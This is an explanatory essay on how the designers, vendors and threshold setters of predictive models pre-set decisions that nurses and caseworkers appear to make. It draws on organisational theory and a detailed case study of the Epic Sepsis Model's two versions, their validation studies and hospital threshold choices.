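# Who decides when an AI model's designers, vendors and threshold setters fix the outcome in advance

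## How a decision can be made before anyone sees the case

Hospitals, employers, banks and public agencies increasingly act on the output of predictive models. A predictive model is software that takes recorded information about a person and returns a score, a number or grade showing how likely some outcome is, such as a dangerous infection, a missed loan payment or harm to a child. A nurse, loan officer or caseworker acts on the score and is recorded as having made the decision. But decision authority, the power to settle what happens in a case, may lie with the people who built the model and set it up. They made their choices months or years earlier, and those choices can leave very little to decide by the time anyone looks at the case.

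A nurse on a night shift might see a warning on a patient's electronic chart for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse can call a doctor, or dismiss the warning and give a reason. Before the warning appeared, other people had made at least seven choices that led to it.

1. The label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No hospital database holds a perfect record of who had sepsis and when it began, so designers use a stand-in. A billing code and an order for antibiotics are both possible, and they pick out different patients.
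2. The training data: whose past cases the model learned from, at which hospitals, in which years.
3. The features, meaning the pieces of information the model uses as inputs. Age, pulse and blood results are obvious ones. Drugs that a doctor has already ordered are a less obvious one.
4. The threshold, or cut-off: the score at or above which the warning appears.
5. The default, the setting that applies unless somebody changes it. A hospital that installs a model and leaves the cut-off alone has adopted somebody else's.
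6. Who sees the output. It could go to the nurse, the doctor or a team in another building, and they could see the number itself or only a coloured banner.
7. What they must do with it. One hospital lets staff close the warning with a click; another requires a call to the doctor within the hour.

All of this happens at design time, which covers both building the model and configuring it. The nurse becomes involved at the time of use, when the model runs on a particular patient. The vendor, the company that builds or sells the model, usually makes the choices near the top of the list. The deploying organisation, here the hospital, usually makes those near the bottom, though the split varies by product. Nurses, recruiters and call screeners are the frontline staff, and an override is a decision by them to depart from what the output calls for.

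Within a vendor, these decisions are spread across several jobs. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, use the professional literature on product teams to describe who decides what in a typical team. Data scientists choose what the model predicts and the threshold at which the system acts. Product designers choose the defaults. Product managers decide which problem the team works on next, and engineers estimate what a change would cost, which can stop the change without anyone formally deciding against it. Defaults matter so much because most people accept them. The standard evidence is organ donation, where consent rates differ sharply between countries that ask people to opt in and countries that ask them to opt out. A hurried caseworker is among the people least likely to look for the settings menu.

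### Why a cut-off is a judgement about values

Of the seven choices, the threshold looks the most like a technical setting, but its value judgement is the easiest to see because there is a formula for it.

Suppose the score is calibrated: of all the patients to whom the model gives 10%, about one in ten really does have the condition. Call a patient's probability p. An alert is a mistake if the patient is well, so alerting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive, or false alarm. Silence is a mistake if the patient is ill, so silence costs p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative, or missed case. Alerting is the cheaper of the two whenever

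p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle of choosing whichever classification has the lowest expected cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, gave the simplest form of the result, which is that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the relative cost of a false positive. This formula counts only the costs of errors, so the best threshold changes if a correct alert also has costs, such as a treatment's side effects.

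If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. With the same model, patients whose predicted risk is between 5% and 20% get an alert under the first cut-off but not the second. Patient data can help describe how each error affects people, but it can't settle how much worse one error is than the other. That depends on how bad a death is compared with a great many needless blood tests and interruptions to nurses, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about error rates in research since the 1950s.

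The range of possible cut-offs can be very wide. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) deals with a model that helps decide whether a donor kidney stays in the regular sequence of offers or leaves it. The paper lists seven values, from 0.1 to 9, for how bad it is to wrongly take a kidney out of the sequence compared with wrongly leaving one in. The cut-off is 91% at the lowest value and 10% at the highest. The reported results use 0.5, which treats wrongly taking a kidney out as half as bad as wrongly leaving one in and gives a cut-off of two thirds.

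That paper states its ratio, but often nobody states one. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) treats the trade-off between the two errors as an institutional preference, and gives a way to infer that preference from an inherited cut-off, such as a 5% probability of default on a loan. By the formula above, a bank that refuses every applicant at 5% or more in effect treats one bad loan as 19 times as costly as turning away one good customer, though perhaps nobody at the bank has ever made that judgment.

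Developers also make a decision in advance when they pick the model with the highest accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which implies a cut-off of 50%. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers there. In other settings, a budget sets the cut-off. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds and fills them in order of score, the cut-off is the tenth patient's score, so it was set by whoever decided the number of beds.

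In an invented example, a model assesses 1,000 patients on a ward, 4% of whom have the condition. At the chosen cut-off, it flags 60% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves unflagged 83% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alert | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 187 flagged patients, 24 are true cases, so the positive predictive value is about 13%. The nurse sees roughly seven false alarms for every true case.

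Whether the alert is worth having depends on how many false alarms a missed case counts as. If a missed case counts as 19, the alert's errors total 163 + (16 × 19) = 467, while switching the model off would miss all 40 ill patients, for a total of 760, so the ward does much better with the alert. If a missed case counts as 4, the total is 163 + (16 × 4) = 227 with the alert and 160 without it, so the ward would do better with no alert. The break-even ratio is a little under 7. The alert's value also depends on where the hospital runs the model. On a ward where only 1% of patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity give 6 true alerts in about 174, a positive predictive value of around 3%.

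Costs can even determine whether a human looks at the case. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds a third option to alerting and silence, which is manual review at a fixed cost per patient, on the generous assumption that reviewers never err. This produces two cut-offs. The system answers no by itself below the lower one and yes by itself above the upper one, and people review only the cases in between. If a missed case costs 19, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, people review patients whose estimated risk is between about 2.6% and 50%. If a higher estimate of staff time raises the cost of a review to 0.95, the two cut-offs meet at 5% and no cases go to human review.

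A deploying organisation can in principle move a model's threshold to suit its own patients and how it weighs false positives against false negatives. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a calibrated score makes this easy, because users know how far to shift the threshold when that weighting or the share of ill patients changes. But developers can also build a score that is calibrated at only one threshold and merely ranks patients elsewhere, so a hospital that wants to move the threshold has to guess how far.

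### What "upstream" means

A choice has to do more than come first to count as upstream, since the choice of paint for the ward came first too. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) has a tighter definition. Tan is writing about computer systems such as databases, but most of the definition also applies to nurses.

For Tan, a decision point consists of the options and information available at the moment of choice, and the criterion for judging the result. One decision point dominates another if its outcome fixes the other's options, information or criterion. A choice is upstream of the nurse's if it dominates the nurse's. The label and the features fix the nurse's information, because they determine what the score measures. Whoever designed the screen fixed some of the options. For example, if the screen lists four reasons for dismissing a warning, the nurse can choose only from those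 four. If the hospital's managers audit response times, they fix the criterion, because a good response is then a fast one.

The threshold determines whether the nurse gets an alert at all. In the invented ward above, the nurse can override any of the 163 false alarms, but the 16 missed patients trigger no alert to override. They depend on someone noticing by other means that something is wrong.

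Designers, vendors and threshold setters can control a decision to different degrees. Setting someone's options gives much less control than choosing one of them, and a nurse who can observe the patient well and has twenty minutes to spare may still make most of the decision. Determining how much discretion staff have in a given hospital or agency requires evidence.

Tan also separates who executes a decision from who may change it. The nurse can dismiss tonight's warning but has no say over the cut-off that will trigger tomorrow's. Designers also choose how easy a decision is to change. An administrator can change a threshold in a settings file in a minute, but changing the same threshold written into the program requires new code. The comparison between databases and hospital wards fails in one respect. The lowest-level decisions in Tan's databases are frequent and individually trivial,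 such as which item to drop from memory, but each one on a ward affects a patient.

In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who sets the goals and chooses the algorithm, from the practical decision-maker, who reviews the algorithm's recommendation for each person and makes the final decision. In their example, an employment service uses a model to predict a job-seeker's prospects from features such as age, gender and care duties. The model recommends, for instance, a funded course, and a caseworker then confirms or changes the recommendation.

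They worry about something close to the opposite of the nurse's problem. If caseworkers may change anything they like, the strategic decision-maker controls nothing. They illustrated this with a classifier trained on a public dataset of 506 housing records, balancing accuracy against two fairness goals. Many quite different weightings of those goals led to decisions that differed from the strategist's in no more than 1% of cases. So a reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred could be serving different values from the ones the organisation chose, without anyone noticing. This is a real objection to the idea that upstream choices settle everything, but it comes from a simulation in which other classifiers stood in for caseworkers. The simulation shows what overrides could do but doesn't measure how often people make them.

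### Older accounts of who really decides

Public administration began fixing decisions in advance decades ago, without machine learning. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how this happened with Dutch student grants. Before computers arrived in the mid-1960s, officials had enormous leeway in judging each student. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. By the early 1980s, officials still formally assessed each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer determined the outcome, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

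The political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term street-level bureaucracy for officials who deal with citizens face to face and use their own discretion. Bovens and Zouridis use the term screen-level bureaucracy for one in which a computer directs the process and the official mostly enters data. In a system-level bureaucracy, computer systems handle routine cases without any employee, and the staff build and maintain those systems. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion then belongs to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who have to decide what a vague phrase in a statute means before they can program it. For example, the people who programmed the Dutch student finance law had to interpret its travel-expense rules, and their interpretation was in effect the law for every student it affected until an administrative court rejected it.

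Bovens and Zouridis are not nostalgic about this, because when a program decides, no official looks out of the window to see who came by car. They limited their claim to large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether nursing or policing would change in the same way.

The nurse's position has more to do with time and information than with rules. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a superior has the right to overrule a subordinate. The superior learns the relevant facts with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed superior makes her own choice, but an uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's proposal because choosing blindly would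 risk something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, despite having no right to decide. Overload and urgency lower E, which increases that probability.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior receives recommendations from a subordinate, and here the nurse is the superior and the software is the subordinate. If the nurse has time to look properly into only one alert in five, and the software always makes a recommendation, the recommendation prevails in the other four. Aghion and Tirole had people in mind for both roles, but software has no career or private interests, so the real authority belongs to whoever chose the label and the threshold. The theory also explains why rubber-stamping need not be laziness. It is sensible for a nurse who cannot check, provided that the aims behind the recommendation are close enough to her own. It becomes harmful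 when those aims diverge, as they might if the designers cared about billing and the nurse cares about the patient. Real authority shifts to the nurse when she has better information than the software, for example because she has just seen the patient sitting up and eating breakfast.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, also consider when someone weighs the costs. They divide a decision into prediction and judgement. A bank that sees a card transaction can predict how likely it is to be fraudulent, but it also has to work out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief. They call working out these payoffs judgement. A clerk can do it one transaction at a time, but a machine can approve or refuse transactions by itself only if someone has already worked out the payoffs and encoded them. These payoffs are C_FP and C_FN in the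 threshold formula. Automation still requires judgement, but someone exercises it in advance, once for all future cases.

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect people to keep exercising judgement where nobody can write the objective down in code. In their 2019 chapter, they speculate that machines will take the common situations, where the best action is known, and the very rare ones, where nobody knows a better action than the default, leaving people the situations in between. In *From prediction to transformation* (2022), they wrote that decision rights will move to wherever judgement is still needed. That could be the bedside, but it could just as well be the vendor's office if the judgement still needed is one cost ratio for everybody.

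### What came before the models

Nurses were already applying rules set by other people before AI models came into use. In 1992 two American medical societies published the SIRS criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response. A patient with a suspected infection who met two of four conditions, one of them a heart rate above 90, counted as having sepsis. A committee, not the nurse, chose the threshold of 90. Checklists and policy manuals work the same way in child protection and lending. Dutch traffic law also fixes outcomes in advance without a predictive model. Since 1990 a driver caught by camera at 15 kilometres an hour over the limit has owed a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the older system a prosecutor could reduce the fine for a driver who showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing, and that the new law removed that power.

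A claim that models have shifted decision authority needs a comparison with the committee and the manual, covering who sets the cut-off, how visibly they set it, and how many organisations it applies to at once.

The SIRS criteria and a vendor's score plausibly differ on the first two points. Doctors set the SIRS cut-offs and published them in a journal, and a nurse with a thermometer, a watch and a blood count could check whether a patient met them. Nobody on a night shift can recompute a score that combines dozens of weighted inputs, and the vendor may not disclose the weights. The difference in scale is less clear, since the SIRS criteria reached hospitals worldwide, probably more than most commercial products do. But a hospital could change the heart-rate cut-off of 90 in its own protocol, whereas it has to ask the vendor for a different label. Yoo and colleagues explain that a vendor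 plans its product around the combined demands of all its customers, so one agency's request may never be scheduled if it conflicts with the vendor's priorities.

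## The Epic Sepsis Model: what the vendor fixed and what hospitals could change

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it added a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Researchers outside Epic have tested the model's two versions on the records of more than a million hospital visits, which provides unusually good evidence about what Epic decided, what it left to hospitals, and how much difference each made.

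Every 15 minutes, the software gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert. The hospital chooses the threshold, but Epic recommends a range, which was 5 to 8 for the first version, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*. Aquino, in the magazine *CAP Today*, reported results from Epic in which 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

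### What Epic settled in version 1

Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. After that, the weights stayed the same regardless of which patients a hospital treated.

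The model's sepsis label came from billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped test the model, said that hospitals and departments bill differently, so a code is poor evidence of who had sepsis. He added that Epic timed the onset of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed it. Patients whose sepsis went unnoticed, whom an early warning could help most, probably had no billing code for it, so the model learned from their cases as examples of people without sepsis.

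Epic also included antibiotics among the model's features. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's prediction can simply repeat the doctor's suspicion. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suspected that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

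Wiens and colleagues tested this with the AUC (also written AUROC), the standard summary of how well a model distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so a perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Dutta and colleagues report that in this test version 1 had an AUC of 0.62 overall but 0.47, no better than a coin toss, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

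The model is proprietary, but Epic told TechTarget, for *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs on their own systems. That addresses the complaint about secrecy, at least for customers, but a hospital that disliked the formula's weight on antibiotics still could not retrain version 1 without them.

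Hospitals still decided whether to turn the model on, where to set the threshold, who would see the alert and what those people had to do about it. Two public hospitals in Houston, for example, showed the alert as a pop-up when doctors and nurses opened the patient's chart, so a high score triggered no pop-up if nobody opened the chart.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of version 1. It retrospectively tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. It used a definition of sepsis close to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

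The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic objected mainly to the threshold. It told Jercich that 6 was a low value, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. It said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. It also said that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model on patients, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

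This is partly fair, since a hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at that threshold, so a higher one would have missed even more. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how patients' scores compare with each other. Michigan could trade missed cases for false alarms, but it couldn't make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

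The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come largely from how sepsis was defined. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.83. So Epic's number was probably accurate for its own definition of sepsis, though a doctor would choose a different one.

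The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis and raised 6,128 false alarms. Of those 843 patients, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. If all 843 count as successes, the alert is worth having when a missed case is at least 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only the 183 count, because clinicians were already treating the others, a missed case has to be about 33 times as bad. So Epic and its critics could agree on every number in the study and still disagree about whether a hospital should turn the model on.

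Other evidence on version 1 is more mixed than the 2021 headlines suggested. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* compares the Michigan study with a more favourable one of the same model by Tarabichi and colleagues. The latter was a randomised trial of whether emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when pharmacists, as well as doctors and nurses, received alerts. That is a different question from how well the score sorts patients. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one health system introduced an alert based on the model. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which alone lowers the death rate.

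*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or visits and found an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's. Real differences between hospitals, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in results. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one likely reason. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. A large cancer centre that bought the model because many of its patients were at risk would therefore probably benefit less from it than a community hospital would.

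In the study that PcMED Project summarises, Epic's score at a threshold of 8 classified admissions more accurately than the older SIRS criteria, which use published cut-offs for measures such as heart rate. But Epic's score typically turned positive 68 minutes after the starting point for sepsis, and SIRS after only 7. A nurse applying the committee's SIRS criteria in that study would usually have identified possible sepsis about an hour earlier.

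### The same threshold with different patients

Version 1 came with a recommended threshold, and some hospitals used it unchanged. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to the emergency departments of two Houston hospitals in 2023. The alert fired at a score of 6, as Epic recommended, and appeared in 5% of visits. For sepsis that began within six hours, its sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were about 42% and 31%.

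Timing was the bigger problem. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The test may even have made the model look better than it was, because staff could see the alerts, which may have led them to order some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

The effect of a threshold can also change while the threshold stays the same. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems before and after the pandemic reached them, using a threshold of 6 throughout. The share of patients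 with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within three weeks of the first case. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but the total number of alerts rose by 43%.

The model and the threshold stayed the same, but hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients left on the wards were sicker on average and more of them scored above 6. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even a correct alert is a burden if the staff are overwhelmed and the response it calls for was designed for bacterial infections.

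The pause is the clearest case in this history of frontline staff changing a decision made before the alerts reached them. They did this by complaining rather than by overriding individual alerts, and it worked because the hospital had people who could investigate complaints and turn the alerts off.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Citing company documents, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis onset with a more widely accepted one.

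Dutta and colleagues describe how Epic divided the work with Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. The hospital group matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters.

| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 |
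|---|---|---|
| Label | Epic: billing codes, with onset at the clinician's first action | Epic: the Sepsis-3 research definition |
| Features | Epic, including antibiotics | Epic: 66 features, which the hospital matches to its own records |
| Training data | Epic | Epic at first, then the hospital if it retrains the model |
| Threshold | Hospital, with 5 to 8 recommended | Hospital, with 25 recommended for a first evaluation |
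| Who sees alerts, and when to mute them | Hospital | Hospital |

The new label is better but still depends on what clinicians do. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Researchers using electronic records usually count an infection as suspected when a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats still doesn't count as a case.

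The choice of label also still has large effects. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing anyone the scores, and checked it against three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of encounters with sepsis was 5,832 under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 under a definition based on the one Medicare uses to grade hospitals (AUC 0.94). A hospital that mainly wants a better Medicare grade is therefore using a model trained to find a group of patients more than twice as large as the one Medicare would count.

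Researchers also checked whether version 2's score still depended on clinicians' suspicions. When they kept only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 seems to rely on doctors' suspicions much less than version 1 did, but it may still rely on them somewhat.

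### 14 at Michigan, 37 at Emory

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had trained the model on their own past patients and replaced version 1 with it, so staff saw its alerts during the study. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of encounters.

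To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

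Version 2 outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also gave useful warning of the cases it caught, with the median time from alert to onset ranging from about 2 hours at Emory to about 10 at OHSU. Even so, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged, depending on the site, did not have sepsis. Michigan had nearly seven false alarms for every true case.

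The thresholds are the most telling part of the table for the question of who decides. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. If both hospitals used 25, the value Epic recommended for a first evaluation, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, because it would miss the septic patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 25. Emory would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms. The two hospitals would be making different trade-offs between missed cases and needless alerts with the same software and threshold, and neither would know it without testing the model on its own patients.

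Local training may itself have changed the scale differently at each site. Since all four hospitals had retrained the model, Wong, Currey and colleagues could not tell how it would have behaved without local training. But a hospital that retrains the model, as Epic advises, has its own scale and so even less reason to borrow a threshold from another hospital.

The score isn't a probability either, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues point out. A hospital that has decided how many false alarms a missed case is worth therefore can't convert that ratio into a threshold with the simple formula for calibrated scores. It has to run the model on its own records and count the missed cases and false alarms at each threshold. Choosing a threshold by a statistical rule of thumb still involves a value judgement. One common rule, which balances sensitivity against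 specificity, gave Mass General Brigham a threshold of 9. At that threshold, the model would have caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases and flagged about 21% of all encounters. When only 2.9% of patients have sepsis, a rule that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight implies counting a missed case as about 33 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not be what anyone at the hospital believes.

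Setting the threshold also gives a hospital only limited control. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold made more than half of the alerts correct, even the high ones that few patients reached. The hospital could choose a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but the available trade-offs depended on Epic's design, the hospital's patients and the difficulty of predicting sepsis.

Epic advises ignoring version 2 scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, because the early score is unreliable without one. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity at Michigan applies to the remaining 70%, so the alert would reach about 42% of all its sepsis patients in time. Changing the threshold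 or the model would not help the excluded patients, but faster laboratory results could.

Many hospitals haven't received these improvements. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organisations, which ran 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2. More than 100 were still using the original model, almost three years after its replacement came out and four years after the Michigan study.

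### What to count

Even a model's accuracy depends on what somebody chooses beforehand to count as one prediction. A patient who stays for five days gets 480 scores. Researchers can treat the whole stay as one prediction and check whether the score ever crossed the threshold, or they can judge the scores as they arrive.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently and nobody had retrained it. The patient-level analysis used each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the entire stay. The prediction-level analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours at every hour of the stay and checked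 whether sepsis began in the next eight.

Measured by patient, the model's AUC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were 6 false alerts for each true one. Measured by prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The software and the patients were the same in both cases. A vendor or hospital committee could therefore accurately quote 0.86 to support approving the model or 0.62 to support rejecting it.

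Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. It discards false alarms that a septic patient set off long before falling ill. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to set off false alarms. Most importantly, a nurse has to decide how to respond to each alert when it appears, without seeing the patient's highest score for the whole stay.

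The drop to 0.62 may not be typical. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran prediction-level analyses and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both groups used retrained models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This probably makes the test harder, because a model gains no advantage from predicting higher risk early in a stay, when most sepsis appears. The false alarms are less open to dispute. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

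Hospitals usually respond to numbers like these by muting repeat alerts for several hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then hides a later, correct alert. If the result holds elsewhere, a setting that hospitals adopt to spare their nurses could cancel most of the model's benefit. The result comes from one simulation with an untrained model, so it's a reason to test a mute before adopting it rather than to avoid one.

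### Who checks

Epic's position is that each health system has to set its own thresholds, and the evidence from version 2 supports it. This gives hospitals formal authority over the threshold, but that authority is real only if they can find out how a threshold affects their own patients, which takes data, analysts and time. Mass General Brigham and the Boston-area hospitals tested version 2 silently first. The four sites in the largest study could not silently compare both versions because they already depended on the model for patient care. The hospitals behind the published tests are also mostly large or attached to universities, and a few have built competing systems, such as Duke's Sepsis Watch.

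The best data on other hospitals come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models within their record systems, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from ONC, the US government's health technology office. Of these hospitals, 80% got models from their record system's vendor, 52% got them from other companies and 50% built some themselves. In the 2025 survey, the share that got models from their record vendor was 74%, still higher than for any other source, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026).

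A company that sells both health record software and models has an advantage over competing model makers, since it controls the system their models have to run in. Singh, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), praised Epic for letting hospitals run their own models in its software, but thought Epic's models needed more scrutiny because it also supplies the record system.

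Local testing has become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals with such models that had tested all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had tested them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and got lower numbers, 65.6% and 52.9%, probably in part because it included hospitals whose models run outside the record system. It also found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did not test most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them once they were in use.

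Hospitals that buy their predictive models are less likely to test them than hospitals that build their own, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using the 2023 survey. This makes sense because building and testing models take similar skills, but it means that the hospitals most dependent on a vendor's judgement are the least likely to check it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes the article, which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Nong worries that rural and poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that vendors designed around quite different patients.

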